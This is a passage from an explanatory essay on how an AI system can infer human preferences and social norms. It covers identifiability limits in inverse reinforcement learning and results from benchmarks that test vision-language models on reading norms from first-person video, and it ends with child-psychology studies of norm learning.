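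Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, saw that this assumption rules out very little. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the person's policy, and P_a contains the probabilities if she always took action a. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R is the value of each state to her. The inequality therefore requires her choices to lead to states worth at least as much to her as those any other action would lead to. If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the inequality holds for every policy. Someone who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so whatever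 she does is optimal. Amin and Singh point out that no number of further observations can rule out the possibility that R is zero everywhere.

Most researchers now use a noisier model called *Boltzmann rationality*:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

In this model, the person is more likely to take better actions but sometimes takes worse ones, and β measures how reliably she picks the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that psychologists, economists and AI researchers all use the model. They also derive a version for someone who settles for options that are, on average, close enough to the best. The model lets us reject the zero reward, because if every Q were zero, the cook would turn the handle on about half of all evenings, and she did so on nineteen out of twenty.

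It doesn't deal with *potential-based shaping*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole sequence of steps, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀) from the starting state, because each later state's Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. The person cannot change where she started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The Boltzmann probabilities don't change either, because every Q in a given state shifts by the same −Φ(s).

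The two reward functions can still look like very different motives. In the table below, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 when the handle is in and 0 when it is out.

| What happens in one step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Cook turns the handle in | 1 | 10 |
| Handle stays in | 1 | 0 |
| Cook turns the handle out | 0 | −10 |
| Handle stays out | 0 | 0 |

Under the original reward, the cook wants the handle to be in and benefits for as long as it is, while under the shaped reward she gets all her satisfaction from turning it. If the handle is out at the start, she can earn a discounted total of 10 under either reward, and she behaves identically under both.

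How much freedom remains? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answer this for a close relative of the Boltzmann model, in which the person also gains something from varying her actions. Pick any value v for each state, and exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy π:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

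Here λ sets how much the person gains from variety, and the sum runs over possible next states. In a kitchen with ten states and four actions, the reward function has 40 unknown numbers. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one, so ten of the unknowns remain undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reaches the same limit and attributes it to the model itself, so a better estimator wouldn't help.

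Behaviour also leaves open the reward for anything that has no chance of happening under the observed policy, according to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This matters for norms about accidents. If nobody in the footage could break a glass, we can't infer from it how much they would mind walking away from the pieces.

For some purposes, such as recommending routes, a system can work without identifying exactly why people prefer what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the overall quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. The reasons behind people's preferences become important when circumstances change. Cao and colleagues compare this to the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people adjust their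 decisions when conditions change, so a pattern found under the old conditions may not last. A robot would face this problem if it moved from a house with a toddler to one without.

### When the observer doesn't know how the person plans

Plain optimality and Boltzmann rationality both specify in advance how people's wants lead to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

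Every possible reward function R can be paired with a planner p that produces the observed policy π, because p can return π no matter what reward it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it means that conduct can't rule out any reward function without some assumption about the planner. They assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so more footage would not help, and neither would watching the same person in more environments.

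The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the conduct can generate the policy, since one only has to apply p to R, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. They then construct three absurd pairs that are hardly more complex than the policy:

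- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the *smallest* immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else

The true pair is probably more complex than these because it has to include the details of human error, though Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, seemingly more so for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would need to reproduce such differences. They support the conjecture with evidence that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that people sometimes disagree with themselves.

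Another of their results doesn't depend on that conjecture. If a pair (p, R) fits the conduct, so does (−p, −R), which reverses both the planning and the aim and is about equally complex. One account of the cook is that she wants to protect the child and is good at it. The reversed account is that she wants the child to be burned and always does whatever is least likely to cause it. Everyone would reject the second account, but neither the footage nor a preference for simplicity justifies rejecting it.

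The results hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true pair had the shortest program. They also apply only to an observer who assumes nothing beyond simplicity, and practical systems all have further assumptions built in. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They connect this to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" alone.

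They also consider whether it would help to look inside the person. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet in poker. She might want his money and think her cards are better, or she might want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he has the winning hand. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which explanation was right, provided the variables meant what their names suggested. With a human Alice, they say, people would watch what she did when she already knew Bob's cards. Even then, people would be relying on a great many assumptions about what humans are like.

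### How a habit gets read as a value

The absurd pair that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does is close to what happens when an algorithm misreads a habit. Suppose the cook turns the handle purely out of habit on 95 percent of evenings. With two options and β set to 1, the Boltzmann model gives

Q(turn) − Q(leave) = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

The model contains no term for habit, so the whole 2.94 counts as preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen maximises some reward under a model of this kind. That reward need not be the one the person has. A robot that planned with the cook's inferred reward might go back to turn a handle even if the house was empty and the doorbell was ringing.

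An observer can compare how well "acts for safety" and "acts from habit" predict a cook's behavior in the clips. Each clip multiplies the odds between the two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities of what happened under each. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that the cook turns the handle with probability 0.95 under both explanations. A clip in which she turns it multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, and a clip in which she doesn't multiplies them by 0.05/0.05. Both ratios are 1, so the odds are unchanged even after a thousand clips.

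In some kitchens nothing could knock the pan, perhaps because it is at the back of the stove and nobody else is home. A cook who acts for safety then has no reason either to turn the handle or to leave it, so we can assign turning a probability of 0.5 under the safety explanation. Under the habit explanation, the probability is still 0.95. Each clip of turning now favours habit by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9 to 1, and ten in a row favour it by 1.9¹⁰, about 613 to 1. A clip in which she leaves the handle alone favours safety by 0.5/0.05, or 10 to 1.

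| Ten clips where nothing could knock the pan | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| Turned in all ten | 613 to 1 for habit |
| Turned in nine | 32 to 1 for habit |
| Turned in eight | 1.7 to 1 for habit |
| Turned in seven | 11 to 1 for safety |
| Turned in five | About 4,000 to 1 for safety |

If ten clips in a collection of a thousand come from kitchens like these, only those ten provide evidence on this question. Doubling the collection helps only if it adds more clips from such kitchens.

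The calculation overstates the evidence from the footage in some ways. It treats the clips as independent, but ten clips of one cook on one evening are closer to a single observation. It also assumes the viewer can tell that nothing could have knocked the pan, although a hazard may be out of frame. And it compares only two explanations. A household norm of always turning handles inward, whoever is at home, would also predict 0.95 in the safe kitchens, so ten clips of turning couldn't distinguish that norm from a habit. To tell them apart, the viewer would need evidence of what other people expect.

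### What different kitchens and different people can settle

Several theorists have proved that observing behavior in varied circumstances can reveal a reward function almost completely. Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity covers the zero reward and changes of unit, such as counting in cents instead of dollars, and no experiment removes it. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when one environment doesn't distinguish between two different rewards. If the learner can design environments by changing what each action leads to, a small number of experiments removes this second kind. If the learner must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time comes close to the best possible result.

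Cao and colleagues show that two settings are enough. If two people have the same reward function but different discount rates, or face sufficiently different consequences for their actions, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. A condition on a system of linear equations defines "sufficiently different" exactly. When the two settings barely satisfy this condition, small errors in estimating the policies can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

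The two pan-handle rewards from the shaping table can lead to different behavior if the cook's patience changes. Suppose turning the handle in also costs 3 points of effort. With γ at 0.9, the original reward of one point per step is worth 10 points in total if the handle stays in, and the shaped reward pays 10 for turning it, so the cook turns it under both. If her γ is 0.5, the original reward is worth only 2 points in total, so she leaves the handle alone. She still turns it under the shaped reward, which pays 10 immediately.

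These results depend on conditions that household footage seldom meets. Amin and Singh assume that people act optimally and that an experimenter can change the environment. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the discount rates, the consequences of each action and the amount of noise, and that both people want the same things. They also assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. If it can also depend on the resulting state, as in the formula for shaping, then two rewards related by shaping lead to the same actions in every environment with the same discount rate, so observing people in new kitchens alone could not distinguish them.

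The closest natural equivalent is probably one cook filmed before and after a child learns to walk. The consequences of a protruding handle change, while what she cares about perhaps stays the same. Two cooks in different homes are weaker evidence, because one may care less. But a large and varied group can help in another way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if a researcher assumes the wrong discount rates, the true reward may not be among those that fit. In its experiments, though, once there were enough different demonstrators, only a small range of discount rates could account for everyone's behaviour, which helped to identify both their patience and their reward.

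Economists who infer preferences from choices have long needed either variation in the conditions people face or assumptions about how people decide. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had been very high for so long that past behaviour could not directly show how people would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues built a model of how people buy and trade cars, estimated their preferences under the existing tax, and used the model to predict the effect of other taxes. The accuracy of those predictions depended on the model's assumptions about how car owners decide. A company with a million clips of tidy adults cooking alone would have to rely on assumptions in the same way, because its clips would vary so little.

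### Modelling ignorance and weakness of will

A researcher can describe the mistakes people tend to make instead of assuming that they act nearly optimally. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people plan to do the sensible thing later but give in when a temptation gets close. Its example is someone who smokes every day and wishes he could quit. An algorithm could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

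In an example from Evans and colleagues, an agent walks through a simple grid of streets and eats twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the agent prefers donuts. Their model allows for the agent setting out for the café, passing the donut shop and giving in. This model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, even though it ate there less often. In an experiment with 120 people, participants who had already seen evidence that the agent preferred the café also gave their highest ratings to explanations involving temptation.

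This answers Armstrong and Mindermann, but it does so by supplying the assumptions they say a learner needs. Evans and colleagues specify which kinds of agent are possible and how likely each one is before observing any behavior. Their agents can be mistaken, tempted or erratic, but none acts from habit. If a cook turned the handle in an empty house, the model would have to attribute the action to a preference, to noise or to a mistaken belief that the child was home.

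Adding a habit to the list would be easy, but other errors would remain. Skalse and Abate have worked out how much error each standard model can tolerate. They count an inference as successful if the inferred reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. Plain optimality tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model succeeds as long as the person's most likely action in every state is the best one for her, even if the model gets the other probabilities wrong. If the inferred reward must also rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value for β.

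A habit that continues after its reason is gone fails even the easier test, because the cook in the empty house will most likely still turn the handle, although she would be slightly better off skipping the effort.

Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of what actions lead to. Both are easy to get wrong for a kitchen. For example, if a learner underestimates how often people knock pans, it will overestimate how much the cook cares about each handle. These results require an exact match. Skalse and Abate expect that small errors in either will usually lead to similar rewards, but their proofs don't cover that case. Their longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large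 errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them.

Robot data adds a problem because the robot limits what its operator can do. Jeon and colleagues point out that a demonstration counts as a choice from a set of alternatives that the learner never sees, and that a wrong guess about the set can lead to a wrong inference. For example, a DROID operator might let a pot wobble while lifting its lid because she has only one gripper. A learner that assumed she could have steadied the pot with a second hand would infer that she didn't mind the wobble.

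### What has to come from prior knowledge

A strong prior, meaning firm beliefs about likely motives before seeing any footage, can heavily influence the conclusion. If someone initially considers safety a thousand times likelier than habit, ten clips of turning in the safe kitchens still leave safety ahead by about 1.6 to 1, but twenty put habit ahead by about 376 to 1. Evidence that discriminates between the explanations can therefore correct a bad prior fairly quickly. The thousand clips from ordinary kitchens leave the prior unchanged because they fit both explanations equally well.

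Starting from a neutral prior does not avoid the issue either. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that in some environments, giving equal weight to all reward functions makes certain policies more likely than others. A researcher who tries to assume nothing about what people want can therefore end up making an unintended assumption about how they will act.

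People cope with the same ambiguity every day. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that humans often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, and infer that they must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. A robot could get some of those assumptions from a model trained on text. It could also learn from being corrected. Jeon and colleagues treat a push on a robot's arm as a choice that carries information about what the person wants in general. If the husband pushed the arm away from a protruding handle, the robot would have something close to the evidence Brandom asks for. A robot that got the norm from text might behave just as well around pan handles after training on a thousand ordinary clips, but it would have learned from the clips only that people turn the handles, and from the text why they do.

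## Benchmarks that ask people and models to read norms from first-person video

A robot that has learned norms from text still has to work out which of them apply to the scene its camera shows. Since 2025, several research teams have tested this ability in *vision-language models*, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. Each team built a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a way of scoring the answers. The items show a scene from the viewpoint of someone in it, and the model usually has to choose or propose what that person should do.

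### How the EgoNormia team wrote its questions

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark that the later teams use as a point of comparison. One of its questions shows someone whose boot is stuck in mud. The camera wearer could step in to help free it, keep back and offer encouragement, take another route, or stand on dry ground and let the person use her as an anchor. The last answer is correct, and the correct reason is that it gives support without getting a second person stuck.

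Rezaei and colleagues produced such questions in four steps:

1. They searched the written narrations of Ego4D for moments involving more than one person. They left out games and took up to three moments for each combination of setting and verb, which gave them 4,446.
2. A vision-language model described each scene. A language model then wrote three altered versions of the description, changing for example who the people were or how far the activity had got. It proposed a fitting action and a reason for all four versions. The action for the true description became the draft answer, and the other three became wrong options. The fifth option was always "None of the above".
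3. Language models threw out actions that would be impossible or harmful anywhere, and questions that a model could answer without the clip.
4. Two paid annotators watched each clip and picked the best action and reason, or wrote their own if none would do. Where they disagreed, the researchers revised the question or dropped it, and then reviewed the survivors for difficulty and variety.

This left 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos. The questions cover seven categories of norm: safety, privacy, personal space, politeness, cooperation, coordination, and making one's intentions clear. In many questions, two categories conflict, as safety and cooperation do in the mud question.

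The second step makes the questions hard because each wrong option would be right in another situation. The researchers gave the language model an example in which a person walking a dog beside a road should keep it on a leash. Carrying the dog would be right for a tiny dog in a muddy field, and letting the dog lead would be right for a blind person with a guide dog. A viewer who knows all three norms still has to recognize which situation the video shows.

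An answer gets credit only if it picks both the right action and the right reason. People did this on 92.4 percent of the questions, and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 53.9 percent. Without the clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 27.8 percent, barely above the 25.3 percent it would have scored by always choosing the same option. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 39.8 percent with the clip and 17.7 percent without it. With a written description of the scene instead of the clip, GPT-4o rose only to 21.0 percent, but o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, rose from 15.0 to 41.5 percent. A description can therefore supply much of the necessary information, provided the model reasons enough about it.

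The filtering widened both gaps. The researchers had removed questions that a model could answer without the video, which accounts for part of the drop in scores when the video is withheld. Most of the questions that divided the annotators had also been removed, which partly explains why people did well. The human score is 100 percent on a "verified" subset of 200 questions because the subset contains only questions on which five annotators agreed. Published versions of Rezaei and colleagues' paper give different scores for the best model on that subset. The results table in the full conference paper gives 64.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the abstract in the conference's online record gives 58 percent.

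The input format also affected the scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, scored 45.3 percent when the researchers pasted the frames into one large picture and 32.3 percent when they gave it the clips as video. That gap is almost as large as the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models received no audio in the main test. They all date from 2025 or earlier, so the 53.9 percent score doesn't measure the best models of late 2026.

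### Whose norm the answer key records

The correct answer in EgoNormia is the action that the annotators judged most fitting, regardless of what the camera wearer did. Annotators watched the clip up to the moment of decision and chose an action. They then saw what happened next, but could not change their answer. If the wearer in the mud scene had walked away, the answer key would be the same. A team could therefore build an equally good benchmark from footage of people who behave inconsiderately.

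The high human score therefore shows that viewers can apply norms to a clip. The annotators knew how to treat a person stuck in mud long before they saw one on Ego4D, so the score doesn't show that they learned those norms from the clip, or even that anyone in it follows them.

Rezaei and colleagues did collect something closer to evidence about the footage. After choosing, each annotator recorded whether the wearer went on to do what the annotator had recommended. These answers don't affect the scores, and the published results don't include how often the two matched. A match in nine clips out of ten would suggest that much of the conduct in Ego4D fits its viewers' norms, but it wouldn't show whether the wearers acted from a norm, from habit or for convenience.

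The answer key is evidence of a norm among the annotators, since two strangers independently picking the same action shows a little of what they expect of people. But all 90 annotators lived in the United States, so the key reflects American expectations even for clips from Kigali or Tokyo. The comments of Ego-Exo4D's coaches may also reflect American expectations.

In one experiment, the team tested how much the annotators' judgments help a model. They set aside half the questions as a reference collection. For each remaining question, they found the five most similar scenes in the collection and gave GPT-4o the correct actions for them. Its score rose from 39.8 to 49.2 percent. Answers from five scenes picked at random raised it only to 41.3 percent. GPT-4o benefited from written verdicts on similar situations, which raw footage does not include.

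### What happens when people write their own answers

A multiple-choice test can't show whether a model would have thought of the right action unprompted. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses EgoNormia's clips without the answer options. Its human annotators were researchers, who took 30 to 45 minutes to analyze each clip fully, while EgoNormia's annotators typically took 76 seconds. For each clip, they watched about five seconds of footage and wrote down five to ten visible facts, avoiding loaded words such as "rude". They then listed reasons based on those facts, and at least three reasonable actions based on those reasons. People annotated 190 clips this way, and GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, annotated another 1,230, for a total of 1,420.

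Two people independently analysed 20 of the clips. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.82 on facts, 0.91 on reasons and 0.81 on the set of reasonable actions, but 0.61 on which single action to choose. The sample is small, but it is plausible that people agree fairly well about which actions are acceptable and less well about which is best. This makes it harder to infer norms from behaviour, because a video shows only the action a person took and not the two or three others that would have been just as good. A learner could easily mistake a free choice for a requirement.

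After analyzing a clip and seeing what the wearer did next, each annotator also graded EgoNormia's answer for that clip from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues report frequent disagreement. Low grades mostly went to answers that skipped to a later step, focused on the wrong object, or relied on people or things that weren't there. In a clip of someone mowing a lawn, EgoNormia's correct action is to rake up the clippings, while the action in the new annotation is to finish the current strip. The annotators also thought EgoNormia's answers gave too little weight to immediate safety and coordination with others.

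This audit has its own biases, because the graders had just committed to an answer and their team was building a rival benchmark. They had also seen what the wearer did next, and the instructions let them add that action to their list of reasonable ones where necessary. NoRA's answer key therefore includes some of what people did, though only after an annotator approved it. Even so, the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about EgoNormia's scores, since a model marked wrong for carrying on mowing may have given an answer that fits the scene better than the one in the key.

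Li and colleagues score each response on three things: how well its actions match the reference actions (Q_A), how well its facts match (Q_F), and whether it attaches the right facts and reasons to each action (Q_S). They combine them as

R = (Q_A × Q_F × Q_S)^(1/3)

so that a strong score on two cannot make up for failure on the third. A model with 0.9 for actions, 0.9 for facts and 0.1 for support would average 0.63, but its R is 0.43.

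The best of the 12 models tested, GPT-5.2, scored 0.385, and the weakest scored 0.317. Models usually did best on facts and often worst on actions. Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model from China, scored 0.403 on facts and 0.283 on actions. A smaller version, shown a video of a badminton player holding out the shuttlecock to the person beside her, recognised the game but missed the handover and proposed serving the shuttlecock over the net. GPT-5.4 scored 0.553, but it had also helped check the human annotations, so Li and colleagues use its score only as a reference.

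These scores are useful mainly for comparing one model with another, and they don't work like percentages. When three people each proposed a single action for 30 of the clips, their answers scored 0.257 for similarity to the reference actions. The 12 models, asked for a single action on the full set of 190, scored between 0.281 and 0.386. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that the models know better than people. The people saw smoother video, and their answers were short. Nobody had checked whether they knew the activities, and they did worst on a bouldering scene, where they mistook a huddle of climbers for a ritual or a game.

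The combined score also penalizes wrong reasons fairly lightly. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasons in the human annotations with reasons from other clips, while keeping the actions and facts the same. The altered annotations still had a combined score of 0.830. The support score fell much further, from 0.998 to 0.577, so it better indicates whether a model has the right reason as well as the right action.

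### Knowing a norm and acting on it

The questions in EgoNormia and NoRA ask outright for the fitting action, which tells the model that manners or safety are at issue. A household robot would more often get an instruction such as "bring me the book". *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests models on ordinary instructions like this in computer-generated first-person scenes, so its results concern models and not recordings of people. In each scene the model receives a goal and writes a plan from a fixed list of actions. It can reach the goal by following a norm or by breaking it. For example, it can cross a road at the crossing or walk straight through the traffic. The instruction never mentions the norm, but the picture contains the facts that make it relevant.

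The 550 scenes cover eleven kinds of task, including queueing, turning off taps, washing used dishes and staying out of private rooms. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and scored separately whether each model reached the goal and whether it followed the norm. As of August 2026, the paper reported that the models reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials, followed the norm in 24.7 percent and did both in 20.3 percent. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, a model reached the goal but broke the norm.

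Naming the broad category, such as traffic rules, raised the share of trials with both to 34.5 percent, and stating the exact rule raised it to 50.6 percent. The models never returned shared objects or washed used dishes, two things people do after the main task is over, until somebody stated the norm. They then did so in 50.0 and 42.7 percent of trials, respectively.

The researchers then kept to Gemini 3 Pro and varied the kind of help it received. All figures are percentages of the 550 scenes.

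| Help given with the goal and the picture | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Five general norms from a written collection | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| The broad category of the norm | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Relevant facts about the scene, but no rule | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| The rule itself | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |

The most important result is in the fourth row, where Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm three times as often when it had a human-written description of the relevant objects and their locations. The description stated no norm and suggested no action, so the norm must have come from the model. The second row supports this reading, because giving the model written norms barely helped, and it should have helped if the model had never learned them.

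Gemini 3 Pro therefore seems to have learned most of these norms but not applied them. It was trained largely on text, so reporting bias probably hasn't kept norms about everyday matters such as queues and taps out of its training. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model to write a hint about the relevant norm from the picture. With those hints, Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm in 50.2 percent of scenes.

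The argument has weak points. A person chose which facts to describe, and under Grice's maxim of quantity a listener may assume that whatever a speaker mentions is worth mentioning, so the description "the tap is running" also hints that the tap matters. This fits the view that the model already knew the norm, but the model may have lacked a sense of what was important rather than the ability to see the tap. Nobody checked whether the five general norms suited each scene, so the poor result in the second row could reflect bad retrieval. The comparison used only one model.

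EgoNormia had reached a compatible conclusion by examining models' written reasoning on 100 questions. It attributes more than 70 percent of the errors to faulty reasoning about norms and fewer than 25 percent to misperceiving the scene. Together, the two results suggest that models often see the relevant detail but don't recognize that it matters.

Even when given the exact rule, the three models tested in NormAct broke it in more than a third of trials. Having the rule reduced failures to recognise the norm from 47.3 to 12.5 percent of trials, but cases in which a model gave up the goal to follow the norm, or broke the norm to reach the goal, rose from 6.8 to 21.9 percent.

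### Following a rule that contradicts custom

Newer models seem better at following norms when somebody states them. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts models in charge of a simulated household robot that lives with a family for a week and receives the household's rules. One part follows a Korean family celebrating Seollal, the Lunar New Year, and models pass an episode if the robot does what the family's customs require. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.7 did best, passing 87 percent of these episodes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 85 percent, and the much older GPT-4o passed 37 percent.

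A model could pass some of these episodes from general knowledge of Korean customs. To test for this, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for instance by requiring the robot to serve the children before the elders. Seven leading models had passed 57 of their attempts under the original rules, and 56 of those 57 also passed under the reversed rules. The models were evidently following the rule they had been given, even when it went against custom.

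This is useful in a robot because households differ. But the robot was told that the children eat first. In a real home, it might have to notice over several dinners that the children's bowls are filled before the grandfather's, and work out whether that is a rule or just a way to keep hungry children quiet. The reversed episodes don't test this. There are also few of them, and all come from one family's holiday.

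LUDIUS includes some norms that nobody states to the robot. In its safety episodes, models were expected to apply common knowledge, for example by throwing away broken glass instead of leaving it on a counter. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 86 percent, and GPT-6 Astra passed 78 percent. These rates are far higher than the 24.7 percent in NormAct, but they are only loosely comparable because the models are newer, the tasks are different, and the LUDIUS robot's standing instructions describe it as a considerate member of the household. That description may work like the broad reminder that doubled Gemini 3 Pro's compliance in NormAct. If so, adding a sentence to the prompt can close some of the gap between knowing a norm and applying it.

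The models were weaker where a norm depends on what somebody else knows or expects. Across six models, Kim and colleagues found a pass rate of 87.4 percent on episodes about remembering residents' preferences and routines, and 66.1 percent on episodes about what a resident knew, believed or felt. Social norms in Bicchieri's sense rest on people's expectations of one another, so the second figure probably better indicates how such a robot would handle an unfamiliar courtesy.

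### Norms that nobody has written down

All the norms in these benchmarks are ones that somebody was able to put into words, so the results don't show whether text leaves out other norms. To make a NormAct scene, the researchers first had to state the norm and then write a way to check whether a plan followed it. The LUDIUS team had to give the robot its household rules in words, and every correct answer in EgoNormia comes with a written reason. In Collins's terms, these norms are mostly relational, like the rule about pan handles.

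His collective kind is missing from these benchmarks almost by definition. Suppose people in some town share a sense of how long to keep chatting at the door before letting a visitor go, and nobody has ever described it. A model might get this right or wrong, but a benchmark with written rules would not measure this. The finding that models leave known norms unused can't be extended to such cases, because the models may have had no chance to learn them. Video would also be most valuable for these norms, if it carries them.

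A benchmark could get closer to unspoken norms by asking people for judgments without reasons. Someone who has never thought about doorstep conversations can still watch one and say that it ended too abruptly. EgoNormia's annotators made this kind of judgment when they picked the best action, but they had to choose from options proposed by a language model or write an alternative and justify it. The model is unlikely to have proposed an action that follows a norm missing from text. NoRA's annotators wrote their own actions without being given options, so their answers were more likely to reflect unwritten norms, but they also had to give a reason for each action.

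### Mistaking someone else's action for one's own

To learn a norm from video of several people, a viewer must also know whom it applies to. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that models often get this wrong. It used ordinary photographs, not first-person video, and asked the model to treat the camera's position as its own. One photograph shows a baseball game from behind home plate, where the umpire stands, so the right action is to lean forward to judge the pitch. The wrong options include holding the bat ready, which the batter is already doing, and crouching with a glove, which is the catcher's job. Only one person can hold each of these roles, so copying the batter or the catcher is clearly a mistake.

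One person who answered 200 of the 1,000 questions got 94.5 percent right, while GPT-5.4, the best model tested, got 66.1 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 percent when the right answer was passive, such as watching, but 50.9 percent when it called for doing something. On the four-option questions, when most models were wrong, they tended to choose actions that other people in the picture were performing. Jung and colleagues then included an action visible in the clip among the options for some of EgoNormia's questions, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by nearly half. Scores on EgoNormia would evidently have been lower if more of its wrong answers had come from the scene.

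Jung and colleagues gave five open models extra training on an existing collection of questions and answers about first-person footage, and all five then scored lower on the benchmark. Google's Gemma 4 dropped from 51.7 to 18.4 percent, which is below chance. The researchers' explanation is that first-person footage usually shows the wearer's hands, so a model can learn to report what the hands are doing without working out its own position in the scene. In photographs without such hands, it then has few cues except other people. Training on questions like those in the benchmark raised the models' scores, but they remained below the human score.

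This matters because many norms depend on a person's role. For example, a dinner guest generally may not taste the sauce from the pan, though the cook may. A robot that models its own conduct on whatever it sees people do could learn the wrong lesson even from footage in which everyone behaves well.

Models also have difficulty with timing, which is central to courtesies such as waiting for someone to pass. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AIRIS*, wrote 8,000 questions about 357 first-person clips from the web and showed each model only the footage up to the moment of the question. The best of 45 models scored 93.6 percent on noticing cues such as where someone is looking or pointing. None reached 14.7 percent on the whole response, a strict standard under which an answer failed if any part was wrong, including whether to step in, what kind of action to take and exactly what to do. When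 the correct answer was that it was too early to tell what the other person wanted, models still named a specific intention in 26 to 51 percent of cases, depending on the model family.

Zhou and colleagues also asked whether anyone in the clip had broken a social norm. Breaches were rare, even though the team had selected the clips for their social interaction, which is not how most kitchen footage is chosen. A model could therefore have scored well by always answering no, and the team had to design the score to prevent this.

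## Experiments on learning norms by watching: children, and models given arbitrary rules

A model can answer many EgoNormia questions because it has already read about the norms involved. An experimenter who wants to test whether watching can teach a norm has to invent an action or rule that the learner has never met. Psychologists have done this with infants and small children, and computer scientists did it with language models in 2026. The results depend heavily on what the learner adds to what it sees, such as an assumption that people who act oddly have a reason.

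### Three-year-olds and the puppet

In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016), an adult rummaged in a bag in front of a three-year-old. She pulled out an object and a piece of wood, laughed in surprise, and used the wood to push the object across the table. A puppet that had been "asleep" then woke up and pushed the same object with the same wood, but held the wood differently. Some of the children objected, even though the object ended up in much the same place.

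Each of the two experiments involved 48 children from German daycare centres, 16 in each of three groups, and each child saw four such tasks. In one group, the adult looked at the child and said "Look!" before acting. In another, a stranger at a separate table performed the same action on purpose but paid the child no attention. In the third, the stranger performed the action by accident and said "Oops!"

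The second experiment removed the remaining hints that there was a proper way to do each task. The adult now used junk that she took from a rubbish bag, such as a damaged snail shell and a piece of bark. The table gives the average number of tasks, out of four, in which a child protested.

| How the adult acted | Things from her own bag | Junk from a rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
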